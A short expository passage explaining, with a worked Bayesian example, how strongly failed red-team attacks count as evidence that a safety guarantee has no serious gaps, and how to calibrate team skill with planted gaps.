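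Failed attacks are good evidence that a guarantee has no serious gaps only if the attackers are skilled enough to find them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious gap exists, and a skilled team would find it 30% of the time. If ten independent teams find nothing, the chance that a gap exists falls to about 3%. If each team would find it only 3% of the time, the chance is still about 42%. Developers can estimate a team's skill by planting known gaps and counting how many it finds, although the real gap may be harder to find than the planted ones. The teams should also have at least the access, tries and tools that the guarantee allows an attacker, since their failure is weak evidence that better-equipped attackers would fail.
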